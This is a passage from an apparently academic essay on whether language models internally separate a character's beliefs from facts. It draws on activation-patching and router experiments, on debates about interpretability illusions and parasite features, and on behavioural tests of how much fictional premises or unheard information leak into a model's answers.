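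They first looked for a subspace that controls the colour itself. The subspace trained on questions about Anna's belief had almost as much effect on questions about the facts. It should have had little effect on those if belief and reality had separate colour subspaces, so they concluded that both colours use a common "value slot".

They then made the swap at the last token of the question, using a donor sentence about a belief or a fact concerning a different object in a different colour. A belief donor made the model switch from the cup's real colour to the one Anna believed it was, and a reality donor did the reverse. This happened in every test case. The model never output the donor's own colour, as it would have if the swap had carried that colour over. Steele and colleagues call each of these subspaces a "router".

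| Base model | Colour subspace, effect on the other kind of question | Router, largest effect on the other kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 16% |

The figures are shares of each subspace's effect on the kind of question it was trained on. Before running the Mistral and OLMo-2 experiments, the researchers decided to count the routers as separate only if the second figure stayed below 30%. The routers were also nearly perpendicular, which is weak evidence by itself in a space this large but agrees with the results of the interventions.

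An ablation supports the claim that models normally use the routers. Removing the belief router's directions from OLMo-2 during an ordinary run reduced accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and the answers shifted towards the real colour. Removing the reality router reduced accuracy on factual questions from 100% to 2%. Removing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, although its starting accuracies were only 60% and 77%.

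The study also separates two ways that a belief can reach the value slot. The text can state Anna's belief, or the model may have to infer it from which of two painters she saw. Changing which painter the character saw altered the inferred belief in about 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about visibility changed the answer in at most 5% of cases. In the base models, a subspace trained on one route had 74% to 97% as much effect on the other route as on its own. Only the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B fell below this range, to 47% in one direction of transfer.

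### Whether the slot rules out a tag

In a plain-language summary, Steele and colleagues contrast a tagged value with a neutral value that something else selects, and they favour the second. Their experiments don't fully separate the two. In the tag model, blue has the same code e(blue) whoever believes it, so a subspace trained to change the colour should work equally well for questions about beliefs and questions about facts. The shared slot is strong evidence against separate colour subspaces for beliefs and facts, but we would also expect it if the model used tags.

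The activations over the colour words also contain information that could serve as a tag. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe on these activations classified each colour word as coming from the belief clause or the reality clause with perfect accuracy in layers 1 to 28. With shuffled labels, the results were near chance. Steele and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to the subspace that controls the colour. The probe might only be detecting nearby words such as "believes" and "reality", and the model might not use that information. Alternatively, the information could be the address that the router's query has to match.

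The missing experiment would exchange only this clause information between "blue" and "red", without changing the colours. If Anna's answer became "red", the model would be using a marker on the content. Prakash and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they exchanged the activations over the two drinks, and the answers changed. Steele and colleagues suggest that their router may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but they haven't tested how attention matches it with the colours.

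It also isn't entirely clear where the slot is. The paper places it at the colour word, but in its worked example the swap happens "at the moment of answering". Both questions then require the model to output a colour, so a shared colour code at that point would be much less surprising than one over the story's text.

A subspace optimised to change an answer may do so in a way the model doesn't normally use, although the ablation and the transfer between questions make that less likely. One control failed on the Qwen models because adding a belief signal to a question already about belief partly disrupted the answer. Qwen2.5-7B met the accuracy requirement on only one of five story samples, whereas Qwen2.5-14B met it on all five. The stories use a few fixed templates, although the slot result held when materials replaced colours, and one model's router still worked when "believes" became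 "reckons" or "is convinced".

The models completed "The cup is" with the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, as Cosmides and Tooby's default predicts. But the model also has a separate reality router, so the network may mark facts in some way rather than leave them untagged.

### One router for beliefs, paintings and yesterday

The cup might be blue in someone's belief, in a painting, in a dream or in the past. In their companion study, Steele and colleagues trained a subspace to control the colour in hypothetical sentences, such as "If things were different, the cup would be blue", and applied it unchanged to other contexts, including beliefs and past events. On a scale from 0 (the effect of a random subspace) to 1 (full control), it scored 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Attributed beliefs were no more distinct from hypothetical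 contexts than from the other kinds.

This resembles Nichols and Stich's suspicion that people use the Possible World Box for other minds as well as for pretence. If the result is right, such models have a common way of selecting non-actual content rather than a box just for beliefs. The result doesn't show that a model confuses the contexts, since it could still distinguish Anna's belief from the painting. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for two such contexts can be changed separately.

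The choice of models also weakens the result. The belief study found that Qwen2.5-3B couldn't reliably distinguish a belief from a conflicting fact, and that worked examples only taught it to follow the order of the clauses. A subspace shared by belief and fiction in that model may not be the one a 14-billion-parameter model uses to answer correctly about Anna.

Nested contexts seem to need new routers. For "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", the subspace that controls the colour was largely the same as for her present belief. But the router for past beliefs had no effect on questions about present beliefs, and vice versa. The belief study found the same pattern for what one character thinks another believes, although it found each half of the result in only one model. Even capable models failed on sentences like "X might believe the cup is blue", often giving the colour that X actually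 believed it to be.

Another result in the companion study bears directly on belief's functional role. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones go to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour the model reported and another to change who received the object.

| Subspace trained to change | Reported colour changed | Recipient changed |
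|---|---|---|
| The reported colour | 100% | 0% |
| The recipient | 32% | 100% |

After the first intervention, the model reported the new colour but still answered with the recipient for the old one. A belief that the cup was blue would affect both answers. The two answers were less independent in Falcon3-3B, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases, and each figure comes from a single training run of the subspace. Even so, an intervention can change what a model reports about Anna's cup without changing what the model infers from the cup's colour.

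### Markers on training documents

For facts learned in training, a tag could affect what gets into the weights. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources*. They replaced the names of famous people and things with meaningless strings and trained a model on definitions of these strings and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random tags, one for definitions that helped answer the questions and the other for definitions that didn't fit the answers.

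The model then trained on definitions of new strings, again with both tags but without any questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The tag had no meaning of its own and didn't appear in the test questions, so the model must have learnt to treat definitions differently depending on their tag. The effect appeared in pretrained models and in ones trained from scratch, and tended to be stronger in larger models.

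The researchers discuss two natural explanations. The tag may change how strongly training on a definition alters the weights later used to answer questions, in which case it filters what enters the belief box. Alternatively, the model may store all the definitions with their tags and mostly retrieve the reliable ones, which would be routing over stored knowledge. Better answers to the test questions are compatible with both explanations.

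Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reported a related effect in 2024. They found that putting a domain name such as "wikipedia.org" at the front of training documents increased how much knowledge a model stored, because the model learnt to prioritise domains rich in facts. The domain name marks usefulness more than truth, and a model might give the same priority to a source full of consistent fiction. Disclaimers that label a document as false are a harder test, because the model has to learn the claim without accepting it.

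Trained content can also carry a marker that nobody added deliberately. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six similar datasets in succession. A linear probe on the model's activations could distinguish entities learnt about early from those learnt about late with about 90% accuracy, including entities that the probe hadn't been trained on. With further training, the model could also report when it had learnt about an entity. A probe meant to separate true facts from false ones could detect such a marker instead of belief if the true facts mostly came from the same stage of training.

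### Whether routing counts as structure

Someone who takes the structural criterion to require separate stores would say that these models have no box for Anna's beliefs. The models use the same directions for the colour she believes to be real and the actual colour, and in Prakash and colleagues' stories the model seems to work out some beliefs only when asked a question. A functionalist could reply that separate stores are unnecessary, since the models distinguish her belief from the facts without them.

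But the models do contain parts that can be changed separately. Each router has its full effect on its own kind of question and little on the other, which comes close to passing Sternberg's test. These parts are mechanisms for selecting content, not collections of beliefs. Once tags count as boxes, most structuralists would need the structural criterion to require only that something inside the system marks the difference. Routing of this kind would meet that criterion, but purely positional shortcuts wouldn't.

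Davies's requirement of a common cause is a good way to make this distinction. A single router that works for different names, objects and verbs of belief explains many correct answers at once. The results meet this requirement within Steele and colleagues' templates, but the subspace changes between Prakash and colleagues' two sets of stories, which suggests that the common cause may not extend much further. There could be one mechanism whose directions shift with the style of the text, or several mechanisms that happen to follow the same steps.

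Routing doesn't automatically satisfy the functional criterion either. Both studies mainly measure whether the model names the right colour or drink, which is a small part of the role of a belief. They don't establish that the router also controls what the model infers from Anna's belief, such as whether she would think the cup matches the saucer or what she will do if asked for a blue one. The sorting-rule experiment gives a reason to check, because it changed the reported colour but not the inference from it. If the same happened with Anna's cup, the router would select the answers to questions about her belief, and some other part of the network would have to keep that belief out of the model's reasoning about the facts.

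## Interventions that test whether a separation is used

A researcher who finds a difference between "red" and "blue" in Anna's story still has to show that the model uses it. Suppose someone adds a neuron with no outgoing connections to a model that already handles the story correctly. The neuron has the value 1 over contents that a character believes and −1 over facts. A probe could use it to separate the two boxes perfectly, but the model would produce the same text without it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar neuron that encodes the gender of a sentence's subject.

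Ordinary networks also have room for information that they never use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an example in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, where a matrix converts the values of a feed-forward step's 3,072 hidden units into a vector of 768 numbers. The conversion discards at least 2,304 dimensions, but a probe on the hidden units can use those as easily as the rest. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw on philosophical work that sets a higher standard, close to Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement, under which the model must exploit an internal state, not just contain it.

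### Swapping part of an activation

An interchange intervention changes a candidate structure while the model is running. The researcher runs the model on a source text, saves an activation, and copies part of it into a run on a base text:

h′ = h + P(h_source − h)

Here h is the base activation at one layer and token, h_source is the activation at the matching place in the source run, and the matrix P projects a vector onto the candidate subspace. Steele and colleagues use this form of swap with P = RRᵀ. If P is the identity matrix, the swap replaces the whole activation.

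In a base story, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is really red. In a source story, she believes it is green, but it is really yellow. The researcher takes the subspace that supposedly holds Anna's beliefs and replaces its activations in the base story with those from the source story, then asks the model what colour Anna thinks the cup is and what colour it really is. Both questions can follow the same patched story, because the model's vectors for the story don't depend on the text after it. Since all four colours are different, each answer shows which story it came from and whether it matches Anna's belief or the cup's real colour.

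| What colour does Anna think it is? | What colour is it? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Red | The subspace carries Anna's belief but not the real colour |
| Green | Yellow | It carries both colours |
| Blue | Yellow | It carries only the real colour |
| Red | Red | The swap changed which colour the model retrieves |
| Blue | Red | The model doesn't use this subspace here, or has another copy |

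If the subspace is Anna's box, the model should answer after the swap that Anna thinks the cup is green and that it is actually red. Its other predictions that depend on her belief should change too. It should now predict that Anna will pick this cup when someone asks her for a green one, but it should still match the cup to the red saucer. If Anna believes in the source story that the cup is red, the model should stop predicting that she will be surprised when she sees it. If she believes it is blue in both stories, the swap should change nothing, however much the stories differ in other ways.

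Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. The predictions come from a small algorithm, which here has one variable for Anna's colour and one for the real colour, and outputs whichever the question asks for. If interventions on the network always have the same effect as the matching interventions on the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

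A double dissociation needs one intervention that changes only the answer about Anna and another that changes only the answer about the cup, which is Sternberg's separate modifiability applied inside the model. Let E(U, q) be the share of answers to question q that change when the researcher swaps subspace U. With U₁ for Anna's beliefs and U₂ for the facts, a double dissociation is

E(U₁, Anna) ≈ 1 and E(U₁, cup) ≈ 0

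E(U₂, Anna) ≈ 0 and E(U₂, cup) ≈ 1

The second line is needed because the question about Anna may simply be easier to disrupt.

### Finding the subspace by training

Steele and colleagues found R with distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researcher picks a layer, a token and a number of dimensions, then collects many pairs of base and source texts. For each pair, the algorithm supplies the answer y* that the model should give after the swap. R starts out random, and training adjusts it to reduce

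L = −Σ log p(y* | base text, swap with R)

Makelov and colleagues used the method on GPT-2 Small with sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", which the model predicts partly from a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Swapping a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 made the model choose the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, got about 70% at the same location. But when they searched each attention head in that layer separately, they got 0% for every head, and the two most important heads together gave less than 20%. Someone who tested only one head at a time would have concluded that none of them carried the signal.

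The choice of training pairs affects what a result means. If the pairs contain only questions about Anna, training doesn't penalize R for also changing the answer about the cup, so it is good evidence of separation if that answer stays the same. If the pairs include both questions, with the cup's colour as a fixed target, training searches for a selective subspace. Success is then weaker evidence, because the search may have assembled that subspace from unrelated directions, but failure is more informative.

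### What each kind of box predicts

Five tests help to distinguish the ways a transformer could keep Anna's belief apart from the facts.

- Probe transfer: train a probe to read the cup's real colour from the vectors over the story, then use it to read the colour Anna believes the cup to be.
- Patching the value: find the subspace that controls the answer about the cup, then swap the same subspace and ask about Anna.
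- Patching the marker: exchange whatever distinguishes the two clauses between "blue" and "red", leaving the colours alone.
- Patching attention at the question: ask about Anna, but give the attention heads the queries from a question about the cup.
- Ablation: remove the structure that handles Anna's beliefs and ask both questions.

The researcher has to patch the value and the marker across the story's tokens rather than at the last token, where finding a shared colour code would reveal little.

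| | Probe transfer | Patching the value | Patching the marker | Patching attention at the question | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Component** | Poor, unless both components write colours the same way | Anna's answer stays the same | No effect | Matters only in the heads that serve Anna's component | Anna's answer fails, the cup's doesn't |
| **Subspace** | Poor | Anna's answer stays the same | No effect | Little effect if both colours have reached one token | Anna's answer fails, the cup's doesn't |
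| **Tag** | Good | Anna's answer changes | The two answers trade places | Anna's answer becomes "red", unless later layers check the tag | Anna's answer fails, and "blue" may become an answer about the cup |
| **Routing** | Good | Anna's answer changes | No effect if position guides attention, a trade if an address does | Anna's answer becomes "red" | Anna's answer shifts to "red", the cup's stays |
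| **No inner separation** | Could go either way | Depends on the type of story | No marker works across types of story | Depends on the type of story | Both answers suffer, or only those for one type of story |

Probe transfer and value patches test whether the boxes share a colour code. The boxes share one if the network separates them with tags or routing, but not if it uses separate subspaces. The results are harder to predict for separate components, because two groups of heads could write colours into the same directions of the residual stream. A value patch can still distinguish the two groups if the researcher patches one group's output before the two outputs add together.

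Moving the marker should swap the answers only if the model uses a tag, or an address that works much like one. In the component and subspace models, no marker exists apart from the colour's location. Patching attention works best when the model selects a colour by selecting which token to attend to. If both colours have already reached one token in separate subspaces, the model selects between them by which directions it reads, and patching in new queries has little effect.

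One prediction in the ablation column applies only to tags. If untagged content counts as true by default, removing Anna's tag would leave two candidates for the cup's real colour. Removing a router shouldn't have this effect, because the router for questions about the cup would still work.

"No inner separation" means that the correct answers come from different cues with no common mechanism, so strong results on one type of story should disappear on another.

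Steele and colleagues' results fit the tag and routing rows best, but their experiments didn't include the marker patch that would help tell those two apart.

### Patches that work through dormant pathways

Alignment search judges a subspace only by the answers it produces, so it can find a route that the model never uses. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden units that outputs whatever number x it receives:

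h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The network carries x to the output through h₃. The paper calls h₁ causally disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it, and h₂ dormant because it would change the output but is always 0. Let x be 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run. Replacing the base run's h₃ with the source run's makes the network output 5, as it should. Replacing the component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also gives 5, because it turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1) and 2·2 + 1 = 5. The difference in h₁ between the two runs has made h₂ nonzero. Judging by the output alone, this direction appears to carry x as well as h₃ does.

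In Anna's case, one direction might separate "Anna thinks blue" from "Anna thinks green" even though no later layer uses it. Another direction could change the answer if it were altered, but it never varies in ordinary stories. A swap along the sum of these two directions would change the answer about Anna and leave the answer about the cup alone, so it would wrongly appear to have found her belief box.

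Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in the feed-forward step of layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Earlier work had found that this step contributes little to choosing the name.

| What the swap replaced | Loss of preference for the correct name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| A trained direction within it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
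| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A loss above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means the part that the three main name-copying heads do not read. The feed-forward direction lost most of its effect when the part that nothing reads was removed, while the residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues even found a stronger direction after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers.

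The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing didn't find them. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening on one direction, and the intervention stopped working when they removed the direction's disconnected part. An edit can therefore insert a new fact through a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the old one.

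Wu and colleagues, who include Geiger, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Much of h₃ also lies in directions that cancel out in the output. Without that part, swapping 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so h₃ would also count as an illusion under the test. Wu and colleagues see no reason to expect a network's real representations to lie outside the directions that later layers ignore. They also read the 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. The loss of preference can be large even when the model's answer doesn't change. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 produces a loss of about 50%.

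Wu and colleagues are right that removing the disconnected part is not conclusive by itself. The low percentage is less decisive, because several components often contribute to one signal, and Makelov and colleagues point out that three contributions of this size would flip the answer. The reply doesn't undermine their result with random weights either. If a search succeeds in a layer that has learnt nothing, its success in the trained layer is little evidence of what training put there. Makelov and colleagues concede that their toy example depends on the choice of axes, and that after a rotation the "illusory" direction looks like the genuine one.

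For Anna's box, the dispute is a reason to search the residual stream first, since everything that reaches later layers at that position passes through it. The researcher should compare swapping each subspace with swapping the whole component, and repeat the search with random weights. The test stories should also be different from those used in the search. Wu and colleagues object that in one experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair, so the direction may have learned only to return the source's answer.

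Interventions on the residual stream can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues show that a search can combine a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output, creating what they call a parasite feature. This can happen even when the model normally uses both directions. They prove that an invertible linear map can create such a feature whenever the inputs cluster tightly enough along the separating direction, relative to how far the output has to move. In Pythia-1B, they found a subspace that made a verb's number depend on the subject's gender, so that "the man" went with "is" and "the woman" with "are", a rule that English doesn't have and a competent model wouldn't follow.

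In their other example, they found a two-dimensional subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to record whether to carry a one in two-digit addition, but removing it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces left accuracy at 99.12% on average. Both examples needed a slightly more flexible map than the rotation used in ordinary alignment search, although Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. A researcher could check for this problem by searching for an absurd rule, such as one in which the saucer's material determines the colour Anna believes the cup to be. If that search works about as well as the search for Anna's belief, neither result is evidence of a box.

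### Self-repair and activations no text produces

Ablation can make a structure look unused when it isn't. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that normally inactive later components can take over when an earlier one stops working. Suppose Anna's component normally adds 3 points to the score for "blue", and backup heads add 2.5 only when it is missing. Ablation then lowers the score by 0.5 instead of 3. Because of this self-repair, Sutter and colleagues treat their addition result as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the subspace.

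To control for self-repair, a researcher can hold the later components at their values from the intact run. The drop is then the full 3 points that the component contributed directly. Alternatively, the researcher can disable the backup heads at the same time as the component, with the usual comparison against disabling random heads.

Ablation and swaps can also create activations that no text would produce. In the three-unit network, every natural activation has the form (x, 0, x), so (3, 2, 1) never occurs naturally. Setting a component's output to zero can also create such activations, so researchers often substitute its average or its value on another text. According to Sutter and colleagues, Grant and colleagues (2025) distinguish harmless departures from the normal range, which don't affect later layers, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways.

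Anna's story allows a more exact check than whether an activation looks normal. The swap is meant to produce a model that has read that Anna believes the cup is green and that it is really red. The researcher can write that story, run it, and compare its activation h_target with the patched one:

‖h′ − h_target‖

The activation after the intervention should be no farther from h_target than the activations for two wordings of the same story usually are from each other. This limit would also help with parasite features, which Sutter and colleagues note may move an activation to values that the model does produce, but on other inputs. Such an activation would pass a general check for normality while being far from h_target.

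### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The swap assumes that a box occupies a flat subspace. If a network stores beliefs in some curved arrangement, a researcher could first apply a non-linear, invertible map φ, make the swap there, and map the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + P[φ(h_source) − φ(h)])

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any such map, almost any algorithm is a causal abstraction of almost any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that no two texts produce the same activation in any layer and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that would produce it. Each pair of base and source texts then yields its own combination of coordinates. The inverse map φ⁻¹ can send that combination to an activation that gives the required answer, so the map acts as a lookup table, much like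 Block's conversation machine.

They also found such maps by training. On the task with the two names, Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million weights never learn to choose the right name, but non-linear maps still aligned them with an algorithm for the task. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights. In the 410-million-weight model, a large non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, whereas linear maps came close only after training had finished.

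An unrestricted map would therefore find a box for Anna's beliefs even in a network that had learnt no English, so the structural criterion would exclude nothing. The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, reporting that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and they see no principled way to choose how complex a map may be. Restricting φ therefore requires an assumption about how networks store information, which the intervention itself can't prove.

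New stories are a more practical control. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear maps did badly. A map for Anna's box should therefore also work for Ben's hat, and it should fail on the same network with random weights. Even then, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. To claim that the network has a separate place for Anna's beliefs, a researcher also has to show which part of the network corresponds to each variable.

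### A result that would count against a structural box

For any one story, a researcher can probably find some swap that changes only Anna's answer. A model without a structural box would be one in which no such swap carries over to other stories. The selectivity of a subspace U is

s(U) = E(U, Anna) − E(U, cup)

The researcher would train U to make s(U) as large as possible, applying the same swap before both questions, and then measure s(U) on new names, objects and sentence forms. If s(U) were no higher than for random subspaces at every layer and size tried, this method could not find a subspace for Anna's beliefs. The tests for tags, routers and components would also have to be negative. Exchanging markers shouldn't swap the answers, patched queries shouldn't reliably redirect the model, and no ablation should affect one answer much more than the other across types of story.

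This would be evidence only if the model has two boxes by the functional criterion. It should answer correctly about the saucer, the visitor and what Anna will do, since otherwise there is no separation to explain. The method also has to be able to find a box when there is one. A researcher could test this by using gradient routing to train a network with a known region for characters' beliefs, then checking that the search finds it. If the search misses that region, its failure to find a box in an ordinary model would not be evidence that there isn't one.

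Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, and think researchers should judge a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control. A failed search therefore rules out only the divisions it covered. But if it covered every row of the table and found nothing that worked on new stories, someone who still insisted on a structural box would have to say what kind of structure was left to look for.

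## Testing for quarantine and leakage between stores

If a model holds the contents of a story as fiction, they should affect its conclusions about the story but not its conclusions about the real world. Leakage is a measured failure of this quarantine. Researchers can test for it by asking the model questions, without looking inside the network. The tests are easy to get wrong, mostly because a model that ignores the story also shows no leakage.

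### What crosses the boundary in pretence

Human pretence blocks inferences from the game to the real world, but not the reverse. In *On the relation between pretense and belief*, Gendler (2003) calls the blocking quarantining. Events in a game have effects only within it, so a child who spills pretend tea doesn't expect the real table to get wet. Gendler calls the other direction mirroring. The child works out unstated features of the game from how real things behave, so if she upends the teapot over the table, she expects the table to be wet in the game.

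The adults who acted out a restaurant meal for Nichols and Stich did a lot of mirroring. One diner said he had bad blood pressure and asked whether the lobster was deep fried. Later the waiter brought him an imaginary Japanese sword instead of a steak knife, accidentally beheaded the diner's companion with it, and announced that she was bleeding profusely. The players drew on their existing beliefs that fried food is bad for blood pressure and that beheaded people bleed, neither of which had been stipulated.

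Readers treat novels the same way. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), a study of whether models can detect plot holes, uses David Lewis's theory of truth in fiction to handle facts that a story leaves out. Conan Doyle never states that Baker Street is closer to Paddington than to Waterloo, but a reader can count this as true in the Sherlock Holmes stories, because nothing suggests that Holmes's London has a different layout from the real one.

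Van Leeuwen treats the asymmetry as part of factual belief. In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, he argues that factual beliefs hold across practical settings, govern other attitudes and are vulnerable to evidence. The child's belief that liquids make tables wet governs her pretence, but her pretence does not govern the belief. Each of the three marks suggests a check for a model. It should treat the cup as red whether it is chatting or writing code, use that fact as background when predicting what other people will do, and drop it when given evidence that the cup has been repainted.

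Quarantine in people is imperfect. Imagined dangers can frighten them, and imagination can also affect more than emotion. *Belief and pretense* (2006), a reply to Gendler, discusses "imaginative contagion", in which imagining something affects belief or something like belief. If contagion happens to people who plainly distinguish games from reality, a small amount of leakage can't show that a model lacks separate boxes.

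### Spread, import and leakage

Testing a model for this asymmetry requires three measurements. Let s be a story with a false premise, and let s′ be a twin of the story in which something ordinary replaces the premise. Let c be a consequence of the premise that the story doesn't state, and r an ordinary fact about the world that the story neither mentions nor overrides. Then

spread = P(model accepts c in the story | s) − P(model accepts c in the story | s′)

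import = P(model accepts r in the story | s)

leakage = P(model accepts c in the real world | s) − P(model accepts c in the real world | no story)

Suppose that Anna's cup has a red glaze, and that in her town red glaze dissolves in hot tea. To test spread, we check whether the model concludes that a cup of tea will ruin her cup. To test import, we could ask it whether spilled tea would wet her tablecloth. We would see leakage if the model became more likely to warn a user against making tea in an ordinary red-glazed cup. The figures below are invented, and are all percentages or differences between percentages.

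| Invented model | Tea ruins Anna's cup (story / twin) | Spread | Import | Tea ruins a real cup (story / no story) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 5 | 85 | 95 | 6 / 4 | 2 |
| B | 8 / 5 | 3 | 95 | 5 / 4 | 1 |
| C | 88 / 5 | 83 | 95 | 44 / 4 | 40 |
| D | 88 / 5 | 83 | 30 | 5 / 4 | 1 |

Model A handles the story as a person handles fiction. Model C draws the right conclusion about Anna's cup but also applies it to other people's cups. Model D isolates the story so much that it fails to infer that Anna's tablecloth will get wet.

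Model B has as little leakage as any of the other models, but only because it never used the story's premise. A model that couldn't read the story would get the same score. Low leakage is therefore evidence of quarantine only for consequences that the model does infer inside the story, so leakage and inference inside the story need to be measured on the same consequences.

Dividing leakage by spread can give a misleading score. The ratios of 0.02 for A and 0.48 for C seem fair, but B's ratio of 0.33 is noise. With 200 independent questions per condition, the standard error of the leakage figures for A and B is about two points, so neither differs reliably from zero. To measure A's leakage to within one point either way, a researcher would need about 3,600 questions per condition.

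A premise's consequences are better test items than the premise itself, because a model can repeat a premise without using it for anything else. According to *CRiT-QA* (2026), earlier tests with counterfactual premises mostly edited single questions and didn't check whether a model stayed consistent throughout a chain of reasoning.

The same measures apply to Anna's mistaken belief about the colour of her cup, with the facts of the story replacing those of the real world. Spread is whether the model concludes that she will pick this cup when someone asks her for a blue one. Leakage is how much more often the model concludes that the cup clashes with a red saucer when the text includes her opinion than when it doesn't. Import needs a limit here that it didn't need with the tea. The model should treat Anna as knowing that blue cups don't match red saucers, but it has to keep its own information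 that her cup is red out of her reasoning.

### Facts that a character can't know

When models speak as a character, they often fail to keep out facts the character doesn't know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests this with short scenes. In one, a game character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish where they have hidden a mirror, and a companion asks the character what they said. The model understands the Spanish, and the scene description lists the languages the character knows.

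Each of the 480 scenes has a twin with a different hidden object and place. A reply scores 1 if it names the fact from its own scene, and loses 1 if it names the fact from the twin:

net use = I(own scene's fact) − I(twin's fact)

Lucky guesses cancel out, because a guess is as likely to match one scene as the other. Zhang also ran versions in which the character could hear and understand the speech, and called the share of replies that used it "permitted use". Like spread, permitted use helps distinguish quarantine from a general failure to use the information, as when a model never mentions the mirror under any conditions.

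Across 11 open-weight models, average net use was 66.7 percentage points when the character didn't know the language and 72.2 when the scene marked English speech as inaudible. Misreading the scene explains little of this. Zhang asked the models in a separate call whether the character could understand the speech, and net use was 68.4 points on the scenes for which they answered correctly. In one reply, the character complained of not understanding a word and then mentioned the parking lot. The hidden facts also affected decisions. When a character had to choose between two places to search, moving the hidden fact from one place to the other made the character choose the new place 49 to 63 points more often.

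Five of the six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, fit the pattern of Model A, with net use of at most 9 points in the main conditions and permitted use of about 99%. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a net use of 26 points when the scene gave only the list of languages, and 3 points when it was allowed more reasoning.

Some of the separation broke down when the prompt changed. Gemma-4-31B had no net use of unheard speech in one prompt format. Changing only the layout of the scene data raised this to 62 points, and to 96 on a fresh set of scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B, the use of unheard speech depended on the character description. Changing several features together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from zero to 21 points. If a model has separate stores for its own information and a character's, the order of the fields in a data file shouldn't determine whether it uses them. A researcher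 who had tried only the first format would have missed that Gemma's separation holds only under favourable conditions.

Zhang's results show that stating a boundary and keeping to it are different abilities. Information leaked from the facts to the character, so the results don't show that attributed beliefs alter what a model takes to be true.

### Premises that conflict with stored knowledge

Stored knowledge can also override a premise that a model should be reasoning from. Suppose the premises are "all pigs can fly" and "Wilbur is a pig". It follows that Wilbur can fly, and a model that rejects this conclusion is relying on what it knows about pigs instead of on the premises. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) reports that 11 models, tested on six sets of reasoning problems, averaged 72% accuracy when the premises agreed with what the models knew and 58% when they conflicted with it.

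Harder problems require a model to combine a false premise with true background. For example, a model asked which large river would be nearest to the Eiffel Tower if it stood in Rome should answer "the Tiber". The model has to accept the new location and use what it knows about Rome, so the question tests spread and import together. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that models generally struggled with problems of this type and often used only their stored knowledge, which in this example would give "the Seine". Fine-tuning them on the task often damaged the stored facts. This damage isn't leakage as defined above, because it remains after the premise is removed from the prompt.

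Both studies date from 2025, and current models may well do better. Neither study measured leakage, but both make Model B a realistic concern for leakage tests, because a model that falls back on stored knowledge inside a story will look perfectly quarantined outside it.

### A user's false beliefs

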